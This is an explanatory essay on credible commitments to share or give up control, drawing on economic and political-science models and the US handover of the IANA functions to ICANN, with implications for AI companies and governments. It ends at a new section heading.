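# How a single controller can credibly hand power to many

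## Why a promise to give up control is hard to believe

A founder, company or government that controls something valuable sometimes promises to share that control later or give it up. Others have good reason to doubt the promise, because whoever is strong enough to hand over power is usually strong enough to keep it when the time comes, or to take it back afterwards. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Much of what they know about it comes from studying dictatorships, where there is usually no higher authority to enforce a ruler's offer to share power with a rival.

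The controller is the party that holds control now and has promised to share it or give it up. The recipients are the people or bodies that are meant to receive it. The handover is the whole process of passing control to the recipients, which can take years. To renege is to break the promise, either by refusing to hand over control or by taking it back.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that reneging becomes impossible or brings significant disadvantages. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, adds a condition from game theory that keeping the promise must be the rational choice when it falls due. A credible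 commitment is therefore a promise that others have reason to believe, because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

Even a sincere promise can fail this test. A founder may fully intend to step down in five years, but by then face a hostile competitor or no longer trust the recipients. Outsiders also cannot see the founder's intentions, and an honest controller and a bluffing one will say much the same things.

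Disbelief hurts the controller too, since people who expect it to renege will hold back their money or their work. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that markets thrive only where political institutions credibly commit the state to respect economic and political rights, which means limiting its ability to confiscate wealth. *The Political Coase Theorem* provides some experimental support for the value of commitment. The theorem holds that, without transaction costs, people would agree on efficient policies however unequal their bargaining power. In the laboratory, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. Laboratory stakes are small, so we can infer little about how a government would behave, but the result does suggest that a controller can gain by limiting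 its own power.

### What passes from one party to the other

Control of a working system has several parts, and a controller can hand over one while keeping the rest. One part is legal rights, including the rights to vote, appoint people and set rules. Another is assets, such as land, money, shares or a trademark. A third is the means to run the system day to day, including trained staff, passwords, tools and a lot of unwritten knowledge.

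Suppose a company owns the desalination plant that supplies three island towns and has promised to turn it over to them. On the agreed day, it gives a joint council of the towns ownership of the plant and the right to decide how much water each town gets. The company's engineers stay on under a service contract, and the software that runs the pumps stays on the company's computers. In the first dry summer, the council votes to send more water to the driest town. The engineers answer that the pumps would fail. Nobody on the council can tell whether they are right, and a wrong order could wreck the plant, so the council approves the engineers' proposal to keep last year's schedule.

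The towns now have formal control, the legal right to decide, but the company still has effective control, the practical ability to put a decision into effect, whoever holds that right.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this gap. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent makes proposals. Each can spend effort to learn what the possible projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, for fear of picking something worse, and the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

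Write E for the probability that the principal is informed and e for the probability that the agent is. The principal makes a real choice with probability E, and the agent in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. Put the towns in the principal's place, with E = 0.1, and the company in the agent's, with e = 0.9. The towns get their own choice 10% of the time and the company gets its choice 81% of the time. In the other 9% neither side knows enough to propose anything. If the towns' best plan is worth B to them, and the company's favourite plan gives them on average a fraction α of that, they can expect

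E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

before the cost of learning. With α at one half, this comes to about 0.5B. If the towns hire engineers of their own and raise E to 0.6, while the company knows as much as before, it comes to 0.78B. Their legal position has not changed.

The model favours the recipients by assuming that a principal who knows what she wants gets it. But the company in the example holds the pump software, and could delay carrying out the council's decisions even after the council had learned everything about pumps. Spreading formal control widely can also leave more of the effective control with the original holder. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when several superiors share the right to intervene, particularly if all of them must agree. Each town also has less reason to pay for expertise whose benefits it will share with the other two.

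The legal right is still worth having. Given time and money, its holder can overrule or replace the people who run the system. Recipients also have more reason to learn how to run it if nobody can overrule them. But a council that starts learning only after the old staff have left may have nobody to learn from.

### Three lookalikes

A controller can appear to hand over power while giving up very little, by consulting people, sharing profits with them or passing control to a hand-picked successor.

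*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0-to-5 scale for how much decision-making power has moved from a single authority to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. At level 1, the process only informs the authority, which convenes it when it likes, chooses the question and interprets the answer. At level 2, the participants produce a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. Decisions are binding from level 3 up. At level 4, a stated condition, such as the planned release of a new AI model, automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, the authority no longer controls when and how such processes run.

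Public-input exercises at AI companies tend to rank low on this scale. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at level 1, and arguably also an Anthropic project that asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles a model should follow. One body can also operate at two levels, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Its rulings on individual posts are binding (level 4), but its broader policy opinions are advisory (level 1).

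A level 2 veto is a retained power, meaning any right or ability that the controller keeps after the handover. Level 3 goes further by making decisions binding, but the controller still chooses whether to ask for a decision and can avoid asking when it expects an unwelcome answer. Ovadya and colleagues also distinguish an authority's commitment to follow a decision from its ability to bind itself. A company may announce that it will obey an assembly but have no legal or technical means of making itself do so.

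Profit-sharing also fails because it gives recipients no power over the controller. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of research on dictatorships, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal shares power only if it both divides the spoils and shifts power so that reneging would harm the ruler. They call a deal that only divides the spoils a pure spoils transfer. Their example is oil-rich states on the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens receive lucrative public jobs, forgo political organisation, and gain no hold over the ruler. Similarly, a company that pays the public a dividend can stop whenever it wishes. A contract that courts would enforce makes the payments safer, but it doesn't change who runs the company.

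The chosen successor is the hardest of these to judge, because somebody does leave office. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* gives the main reason for doubt, which is that legislatures and courts cannot easily restrain a dictator because their members will serve whoever appoints them. The remedy it describes is for the dictator to hand the absolute power to fill government posts to a separate organisation, such as a party. Even then, the party's origin matters. Meng and colleagues report that parties founded by a sitting president are typically personal instruments, while parties older than the regime have their own power base.

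Hand-picked successors do sometimes become independent of the person who chose them. Once everyone expects a named heir to rule next, the heir gains power from that expectation and may use it against whoever named them. A founder's hand-picked board could become independent in a similar way, but recipients who counted on that would be relying on luck. A better test is who can appoint and dismiss the next holder of power, and the one after that.

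### Four questions

Real handovers also differ in how well they hold. Four questions help to tell a strong one from a weak one:

- Can the controller reverse the step?
- Would others notice?
- Who could punish it?
- Would that power to punish survive a large gain in the controller's strength?

A controller can easily take back power when the new arrangement rests on institutions it dominates. Rulers close legislatures, fill courts with loyalists and cancel elections, and Meng and colleagues point out that such moves have few consequences for rulers where institutions are weak. They call this a Catch-22 because the ruler who most needs a strong institution to back a promise has none to offer. The ruler may also undermine the handover before it is complete. In a model by Robert Powell that they describe, the ruler offers a rival a permanent share of the budget and can then work to stop the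 deal from taking hold. If that sabotage is likely enough to succeed, the rival rejects the offer. By contrast, some steps are irreversible, such as publishing a secret formula.

A broken promise is hard to notice when effective control has not been handed over. If the controller says "the pumps would fail," others may be unable to tell whether this is true or an excuse for breaking the promise. In the case of AI, Hammond and colleagues observe that an operator might claim to be running one kind of system while running another, and that the monitoring needed to check this raises privacy problems. A promise is also more credible if everyone learns of a breach together. Meng and colleagues describe a model by Roger Myerson in which a ruler's supporters can talk to one another through a court or parliament. They all hear when the ruler cheats one of them, so the ruler risks losing the rest.

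Punishment can come from an outside enforcer or from the recipients. A ruler can ignore a court, but may lose investment and legitimacy by doing so. Recipients can revolt or leave. Meng and colleagues argue that a ruler who faces no credible threat of punishment has little reason to share power. They also explain why rulers hesitate to give others the means to punish them. Rebels who keep their weapons to guard a peace deal can also use them to overthrow a government that has kept its word. The controller may therefore refuse to give a guarantee strong enough to satisfy the recipients. Whether a punishment is large enough to deter reneging depends on how much it would hurt the controller, how likely it is, and what the controller would gain by reneging.

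A promise that is credible today may not stay credible after a power shift, a change in relative strength large enough to make breaking it worthwhile. Patell and Guest note that a sum of money that looks enormous today could look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, so a fine set now might deter nobody later. A government with bad intentions could behave well until it was strong, then renege. Patell and Guest also describe what they call the type shift problem, in which new people take charge or the same people change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Good conduct today is therefore weak evidence about conduct after the shift. Recipients who expect to catch up, however, only need a guarantee that holds until they do.

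### Why this matters for AI

A small number of companies and governments hold the strongest AI systems or the means to build them, and these systems could themselves shift power. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and was giving a personal view, describes one way this could happen in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but machines may soon do the work of all of them. People would then lose one of their oldest means of punishing a ruler, which is refusing to cooperate.

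The timing of a promise therefore matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a deal between the United States and China, made before either has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of holding everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive to share. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that, in bargains between people and AI systems, a commitment device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage.

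Some heads of AI companies say they should not be deciding alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asked on television who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025), and he proposed regulation as the remedy. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. The document does not name a body that would take over those decisions or set a date for the change. It also allows for OpenAI's principles to change, though OpenAI promises to be open about when and why.

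## When keeping the promise pays

The model below illustrates a controller's choice between keeping its promise and reneging, using round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Let V be what full control is worth to the controller each year. After the handover, the controller keeps a fraction s of V each year. It values a gain next year at d times the same gain today, with d below 1, so a gain of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d). If the controller reneges, it gets all of V every year, but with probability p others punish it and it loses C.

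Keeping the promise is worth sV/(1 − d), and reneging is worth V/(1 − d) − pC. The promise therefore holds when

pC ≥ (1 − s)V / (1 − d)

With V = 1, s = 0.6 and d = 0.9, the controller gives up 0.4 a year by sharing. That loss is worth 4 today, so pC must reach 4. If control becomes ten times as valuable (V = 10), pC must reach 40, and a penalty that used to be just large enough is now a tenth of what is needed. Weaker enforcement also raises the penalty needed. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the controller has packed the court that would judge it, the C needed rises from 5 to 20 with V still at 1. If both changes happen, it rises from 5 to 200. Advanced AI could change V, p and C all at once, as a later section explains.

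In the model, the controller decides only once, whereas a real one could wait for a better moment to renege. The model's controller also has no conscience and gains no benefits from being trusted, such as cheaper loans. Finally, the model treats p as given, although people have to decide whether to punish, often at some risk to themselves.

The fixed cost C is the most misleading simplification, because some punishments grow with the value of control. Suppose instead that the punishment is to remove the controller for good, so that it loses everything. Reneging is then worth (1 − p)V/(1 − d), and the promise holds whenever p is at least 1 − s, regardless of V. With s = 0.6, a 40% chance of removal is enough whether control is worth 1 a year or 10.

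### Why elites gave the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed Britain extended the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why these men didn't just promise the poor more money.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot revolt, but with probability q in any year they can seize the economy, destroying part of it. The elite can respond to the threat by taxing itself and paying the poor, or by giving them the vote, which lets them set taxes from then on. If the elite chooses to pay, it stops as soon as the threat passes. The poor foresee this, so they value a promise of payment at this year's payment plus whatever they can expect in future years of unrest.

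Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose the largest possible transfer is worth 1 a year to the poor, d is 0.9 and a revolution is worth 5. The vote secures the transfer every year, so it is worth 10. A promise is worth 1 now and, on average, q in each later year, which comes to 1 + 9q after discounting. If unrest comes in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only 1.9, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If unrest comes in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth 8.2, and the elite can stay in power by paying the transfer.

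When threats are rare, the elite therefore has to give up power, because its promises are believable only if threats are frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany's rulers built a welfare state but kept real power to themselves, even though the country had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Britain and France extended the vote, although their workers' movements were weaker.

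British history supports their account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether Enlightenment ideas had changed the elite's values, but those ideas had circulated for decades before most of the reforms. Another theory is that parties extended the vote to win new supporters. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election, which weakens that theory but doesn't disprove it, since parties can miscalculate.

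Investors seem to have thought that reform calmed the country. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the premium investors demanded for holding British government debt dropped sharply as reform advanced and passed. That fits the revolution theory, but it also fits any other theory in which reform settled the country.

The model's weakest assumption is that the elite can never take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that excluding people becomes costly once they have the vote and have formed parties. If so, the vote is a credible commitment only where voters are organised well enough to defend it. The model also leaves out how the poor manage to act together. Anyone relying on the paper's formal results should also read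 the correction posted by Acemoglu and Robinson (2018).

### How the English Crown came to borrow

Lenders need to judge whether a ruler will keep a promise. Before 1688, the English Crown gave them little reason to trust it. In 1617, James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but would not return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back. He also offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

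The hope of borrowing again gave a king a reason to repay, but North and Weingast (1989) explain in *Constitutions and Commitment* why it was not enough. Wars threatened the king's survival, and a ruler who may not survive the year cares little about his credit in ten years. Defaulting brings money at once, while the punishment, more expensive credit, comes later, so impatience makes default more tempting. Impatience has the opposite effect in the model at the start of this section, where the controller weighs a lasting gain against a single penalty.

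In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne, and Parliament gave it to William and Mary on new terms. Parliament re-established its sole authority over new taxes and soon gained the right to audit spending. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. In the 1690s, Parliament began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The government's lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could make it hard for the Crown to draw on a loan after defaulting on an earlier one.

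North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to these terms. Parliament's supporters had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II, so the threat of removal was believable. The Crown also gained from the bargain, because Parliament granted it enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

North and Weingast report that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. They argue that people would lend far more at a lower rate only if they thought the government had become a safer borrower.

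Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute this reading. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of war and instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no lower rates than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

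*Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) finds that the rates at which London's city government borrowed fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century and had already met Amsterdam's by 1680, before the revolution. The two cities' rates moved apart after 1688 and stayed apart until the 1730s.

Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) is the main reply. It argues that the revolution did matter but that North and Weingast picked out the wrong reforms. Evidence from other countries also helps North and Weingast's general case. Cox and Saiegh report a study of 11 European countries in which a government's borrowing costs typically fell relative to Britain's after it adopted annual budgets, which limited its executive.

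The critics have the stronger argument on timing, since a forty-year fall in interest rates cannot show that lenders quickly came to trust the Crown. Greater trust may still explain the growth of the debt, but so may the state's growing ability to raise taxes. The English case suggests that a controller that binds itself may benefit only after a long wait, so one that needs people's trust within a year or two should not count on getting it this way.

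### A council that can depose the ruler

England's kings accepted Parliament's terms under pressure. But Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that even before winning power, an ambitious leader should want a body that can depose him.

In Myerson's model, a leader needs captains to fight his rivals but can pay them only after he wins, when he is tempted to keep the money. How far the captains can trust him depends on how they are organised. Under an absolute leader, they cannot communicate with one another, so if he cheats one captain, he loses only that captain's support. With a weak court, all the captains learn of the cheating and refuse to fight for him when the next challenger comes. With a strong court, they depose him at once.

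In Myerson's worked example, the ruler collects 90 per period and a challenger appears every five periods on average. His rivals have 30 captains each. To match them he needs 30 of his own, and each must receive 2.5 per period to make fighting worthwhile. The wage bill is 75, which leaves him 15. After discounting, and allowing for the chance of defeat, an honest ruler can expect 100 in all. A ruler with a weak court who stops paying keeps the full 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. He will therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, they never join him. With a strong court, cheating brings him nothing, so he pays his captains.

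The weak court fails here because its punishment comes too late. Against rivals this strong, neither an absolute leader nor one with a weak court can recruit anyone. So a leader who insists on absolute power after victory is unlikely to win.

This reasoning depends on the ruler facing regular challenges from outside. If challengers are rare, a ruler with a weak court can credibly keep only a small force, and he has long periods to enjoy what he withholds. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin both abused their own courtiers, and Myerson accepts that a tyrant can stay in power by spreading suspicion so that nobody dares to coordinate against him. He treats such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader, but people deciding whether to support a leader now could make the same mistake.

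A court also protects only those whom its members regard as their own. Myerson notes that a leader may cheat outsiders without losing any trust at court. A board that can dismiss a founder will enforce the founder's promise to hand the company over to the public only if board members would feel that breaking it betrayed them too. Belonging to the court may not be enough to restrain the leader either. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state, because that strengthens possible challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources.

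### Acting together against a breach

People who together could stop a controller may fail to do so because each waits to see what the others do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest to do so, which requires citizens to be able to act together against a breach.

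In an invented example, two groups of recipients each lose 3 if the controller breaks the promise. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so, and the breach is reversed only if both resist. Each group therefore loses 1 if both resist, but a group that resists alone loses 4, and one that does nothing loses 3. A group should resist only if it thinks the chance of the other joining is at least one in three, so both could want to resist and still do nothing because each doubts that the other will join.

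The controller can make joint resistance harder by treating the groups differently. Suppose it takes 3 from one group and gives 1 of that to the other. The favoured group would lose something by resisting, and would also lose its gift if the resistance succeeded. So it stays out, and the injured group cannot win alone. Weingast argues that citizens find it hard to resolve such differences without some central way to coordinate.

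The fall of James II fits this pattern well. In the 1680s, the Crown rewrote the charters of many English boroughs to shut out the opposition party, the Whigs. North and Weingast report that the rechartered boroughs returned 104 members of Parliament, only one of them a Whig. The Crown survived this because its own supporters had not suffered. Then, between 1686 and 1688, James turned on those supporters too, and they joined the opposition to remove him.

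After the revolution, Parliament put in writing the kinds of conduct that would justify removing a future monarch. People can see from a written list which acts others are likely to regard as a breach, even though the list gives no one more soldiers or money. But if a company says only that it will share control "when the time is right," its critics may never agree that the time has come, so they may never act together.

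The controller usually needs its staff's help to break a promise, so they can also resist. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models officials whose ruler gives them illegal orders. If they might be punished after the ruler falls, they will work half-heartedly. The ruler may then do better with a lawful policy carried out well than an unlawful one carried out badly. But the officials also have to coordinate, and the model has more than one possible outcome, so the same law can restrain a ruler in one government but not in another.

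### When the balance of power shifts

In all these arguments, people can punish a controller only while they are strong enough. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows that a large, fast shift in power can make a bargain fail even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose control is worth 1 a year in total and d is again 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. The controller and the recipients can agree on how to divide this value or fight over it. A fight destroys a fifth of the value and gives the winner the remaining 8. Today the recipients would win with probability 0.7, so a fight is worth 5.6 to them and 2.4 to the controller. By next year the controller will have grown stronger and would win with probability 0.7.

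Both sides would prefer a peaceful split of 6 for the recipients and 4 for the controller to fighting. But next year the controller will be able to get 5.6 by fighting, so it will break any deal that gives it less. That leaves the recipients at most 4.4 from next year onwards, which is worth 3.96 today. Even if the controller also gives them everything this year, their total is only 4.96. They can get 5.6 by fighting now, so they fight.

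A slower shift leaves room for a deal. If the controller's chance of winning rises only from 0.3 to 0.35, it can get no more than 2.8 by force next year. The recipients could then receive up to 7.48 by agreement, well above the 5.6 they would get by fighting.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must break down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2. What the controller can expect from a fight rises from 2.4 now to 5.6 in a year, which is worth 5.04 today. The shift is therefore 2.64, which exceeds the surplus. With the slower change, the shift is only 0.12.

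Powell finds the same mechanism in several other models. In one by James Fearon, a government that is briefly weak offers rebels a share of regional control. The rebels expect the government to recover and take the share back, so they fight while it is still weak. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more. By then, the two sides usually know each other's strength well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the continued fighting.

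Powell admits in the same chapter that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausibly large in practice. A side that sees itself falling behind can often offset part of the change by spending more on its own strength. Outside aid can also help by increasing what one side can offer the other up front. Commitment problems of this kind are therefore most serious when one side gains strength faster than anyone else can respond.

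### Strength before temptation

Recipients need the means to resist before the controller is most tempted to renege. They can often bargain best early on, while the controller still needs their money, votes or work. Myerson's captains can insist on a strong court before the battle but have much less to bargain with after it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have a single year of unrest in which to use their temporary threat to win a lasting right to vote.

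The controller also has less reason to object at that stage. In the opening example, it gives up 0.4 a year by sharing while V is 1, and 4 a year once V is 10. But if the controller expects V to grow, recipients who match their safeguards to the current value of control will make them too weak. Suppose V is 1 for five years and 10 after that. With s and d as before, the controller's gain from reneging is worth about 25 today and 40 by the sixth year, so an expected punishment of 4 would be too small from the first day.

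Early safeguards can also weaken over time, as fixed penalties do when the controller grows richer. The threat of removal keeps pace with the value of control, but only as long as those who hold the power to remove the controller can still use it. Handing over control in small steps might keep the temptation to break the promise low at each stage (see the section on voting shares), but each step must leave the recipients strong enough to insist on the next.

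## How the US government gave up its role in ICANN, stage by stage

In 1998, the United States government promised to give up its role in running the internet's system of names and addresses. It did so on 1 October 2016, sixteen years after its original target date. Control passed to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit company in California, and to the businesses, engineers, governments and user groups that take part in its decisions. The recipients wrote most of their own safeguards before the handover, and those safeguards have now been in place for ten years.

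### What the contract let Washington do

ICANN's technical work is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. ICANN handles changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. It gives five regional registries blocks of the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and the registries pass them on to networks. It also keeps the registers of protocol parameters, the agreed codes that let software from different makers communicate. The root zone file is the most politically sensitive of these records because a top-level domain that is missing from it does not exist for practical purposes.

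ICANN did this work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. When someone asked for a change to the root zone file, ICANN processed the request and NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures. Verisign, the company that also runs .com, then made the change. NTIA had no operational role in numbers or protocol parameters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 report to Congress, NTIA had the authority to refuse a change but had never done so.

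The contract gave NTIA no say over ICANN's daily operations, as the agency's head told senators in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (Strickling, 2016). NTIA could not reject ICANN's budget or dismiss a director, but it could choose who performed the IANA functions. In 2012 it put the contract out to open competition, and ICANN won. Many internet users also saw the government as a backstop in case ICANN ran out of money or fell under the influence of a single interest group.

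ICANN had gained effective control much earlier. The University of Southern California first performed the IANA functions under a military research contract. When that contract neared its end, ICANN took over the university's key staff and intellectual property and gained access to its computers. ICANN could therefore run the system long before it stopped needing the government's approval, whereas the towns in the desalination example received the legal right to decide before they could run the plant.

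### Sixteen years of temporary arrangements

President Clinton told the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatise the domain name system. The department's policy statement of June 1998, known as the White Paper, called for a new nonprofit corporation to take over fully by 30 September 2000 at the latest. Private groups formed ICANN to do this, and that autumn it signed a memorandum of understanding with NTIA that required it to develop and test its methods before taking on full responsibility.

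The White Paper's date passed, and NTIA kept renewing its role. It awarded ICANN the first IANA contract in 2000 and further ones in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. In 2005 it announced that the United States would maintain its historic role in authorising changes to the root zone file, which came close to withdrawing the promise. A year later, in *Continued Transition of the Technical Coordination and Management*, it asked for public comments on the progress of the transition. The White Paper was only a statement of policy, so nobody could enforce its date.

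Meanwhile, the government loosened its general supervision of ICANN. A Joint Project Agreement replaced the memorandum in 2006, and an Affirmation of Commitments followed in 2009. Under the Affirmation, teams that included outside experts and government officials regularly reviewed ICANN's work in areas such as accountability and security. Either side could withdraw from the Affirmation at any time. After 2009, the IANA contract was the government's main remaining formal power over ICANN.

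### The conditions of March 2014

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its remaining role, and it asked ICANN to bring the interested groups together to write a plan. The plan needed broad community support, and it had to meet four conditions:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model, in which businesses, engineers, user groups and governments make policy together;
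- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the domain name system;
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners of the IANA services;
- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA also said that it would refuse any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. This ruled out the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that several governments wanted to take charge. The condition was also the easiest to check, because anyone could see whether a plan put the United Nations in charge. People could disagree, however, about whether a plan kept the internet "open," and NTIA was the judge of that. In August 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that NTIA had not yet worked out a formal way to evaluate a plan. NTIA then adopted a framework that the auditors had suggested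 and hired outside experts on corporate governance.

The contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, and its expiry was the trigger for the last step of the handover. A trigger is a date or event, fixed in advance, that sets off a step. But NTIA could delay this one because it had an option to extend the contract as far as September 2019. In May 2015 it asked the groups drafting the plan how long they needed, and in August it extended the contract by a year. CircleID's *IANA Contract Extended One Year, Announced Department of Commerce* (2015) reported the agency's explanation that the community needed time to finish its work. The delay therefore helped the recipients, but a less willing agency could have used the same option to put off the handover for four years.

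### Drafting a replacement

The announcement surprised most of ICANN's community. In a 2022 retrospective, Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who took part in the negotiations, recall general support for the idea but serious doubts about whether ICANN was ready to stand alone. ICANN stood to gain from the plan and was convening the people who would write it. At a meeting in London that summer, the groups within its Generic Names Supporting Organization, which makes policy for domains such as .com, issued the first joint statement in the organisation's history. They demanded a way to hold ICANN's board to account once NTIA's role ended.

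The work then ran on two tracks. On the technical side, a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities asked the users of each IANA function to draft their own part of the plan. The regional registries and the engineers who write internet standards finished theirs in January 2015. Both already had organisations outside ICANN that dealt with ICANN under existing agreements. For domain names, ICANN did the work itself, and the drafters had to decide who would supervise ICANN. Their group of 19 members and 115 other participants debated whether to create an outside body to do this or leave ICANN in charge under stronger controls, and they missed the January deadline.

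Another group, which worked on the controls, separated the reforms that ICANN had to adopt or commit to before the contract ended from those that could wait. It also tested its proposals against nearly forty imagined crises, such as insolvency or capture by one interest group. In one, ICANN withdrew from the Affirmation of Commitments, which would have ended the regular reviews of its performance, so the group required ICANN to write those reviews into its bylaws.

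NTIA strengthened the drafters' bargaining position by refusing to give up the contract until both tracks were complete. ICANN therefore had a reason to accept limits on its board while it still wanted the handover. The reforms that the group had put off moved more slowly. In October 2021, five years after the handover, work on transparency, staff accountability, diversity and the office of the ombudsman was still unfinished. ICANN also still lacked a standing panel to hear independent reviews of its decisions, which was an older obligation. ICANN's board was only partly responsible, because some of the unfinished work fell to the community groups themselves. Still, the contrast fits the argument that recipients should get their safeguards early.

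By Strickling's count, the drafting took more than 26,000 working hours, 33,000 emails, 600 meetings and calls, and millions of dollars in legal fees. ICANN's board sent the completed proposal to Washington on 10 March 2016 and adopted the new bylaws on 27 May. On 9 June, NTIA (2016) announced that the proposal met its conditions. The outside experts had judged a takeover of ICANN by governments or companies to be extremely unlikely.

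ICANN and Verisign ran the new system for changing the root zone file alongside the old one for 90 days to check that it produced the same results. Nobody ran a similar trial of the new powers over the board. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) explained that these powers were a last resort, which the agency hoped the community would never need, and so did not lend themselves to testing. That is a reasonable answer, but it meant that nobody knew whether the groups would act together if they needed to use the powers.

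The contract expired on 1 October. On 20 October, NTIA released Verisign from its duty to seek approval for changes to the root zone file, according to the agency's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016).

### What replaced the contract

The new arrangements differ among the three functions. The five regional registries now buy ICANN's numbering services under a contract that sets performance standards. The engineers kept their existing agreements on protocol parameters. For names, ICANN set up an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which does the work under a contract with ICANN. A committee of customers monitors PTI's service, and periodic reviews can recommend changes, including separating PTI from ICANN. Verisign still maintains the root zone file, now under an agreement with ICANN alone.

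Users of the naming service are in a weaker position than the regional registries, because ICANN supervises its own affiliate on their behalf. These users therefore depend more on the Empowered Community, an association under California law that can enforce its powers over ICANN in court. Its five members are three organisations that make policy for generic domains, country domains and internet numbers, and two committees that represent ordinary users and governments.

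CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2016), by the group that designed the controls, sets out seven powers. In the final version, the Empowered Community can:

- reject ICANN's budgets and its strategic or operating plans;
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws;
- approve or refuse changes to the fundamental bylaws and the articles of incorporation;
- remove individual directors;
- recall the entire board;
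- start an independent review, with a binding ruling that courts can enforce;
- reject board decisions about reviews of the IANA functions, including decisions about separating PTI.

The governments' committee cannot use these powers alone. It also cannot take part when the others challenge a board decision based on the committee's advice. Otherwise, governments could help protect decisions they had advised the board to make.

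### How the community removes the board

The bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted lay down each step and deadline for recalling the board:

1. An individual submits a petition to one of the five members, which has 21 days to accept or reject it.
2. At least two other members must support the petition within the next 7 days.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within a further 21 days, or at its next public meeting. The whole board is expected to attend.
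4. Each member then has 21 days to support the recall, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as abstaining.
5. If at least four members support the recall and no more than one objects, the association notifies ICANN's secretary, and every director except the president loses office at once.

The whole process takes about ten weeks, or longer if the forum waits for a public meeting. Removing the board requires the support of four of the five members, so any two can block it by doing nothing. If the directors refuse to leave, the community must first try mediation. It can then start an independent review if three members support this and no more than one objects. The steps needed to start a review can take another ten weeks.

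This works like Myerson's court, which can depose the ruler, but much more slowly. The delay matters little if the board has passed a bad budget, but more if it is about to approve something that nobody can undo.

### Why the government went through with it
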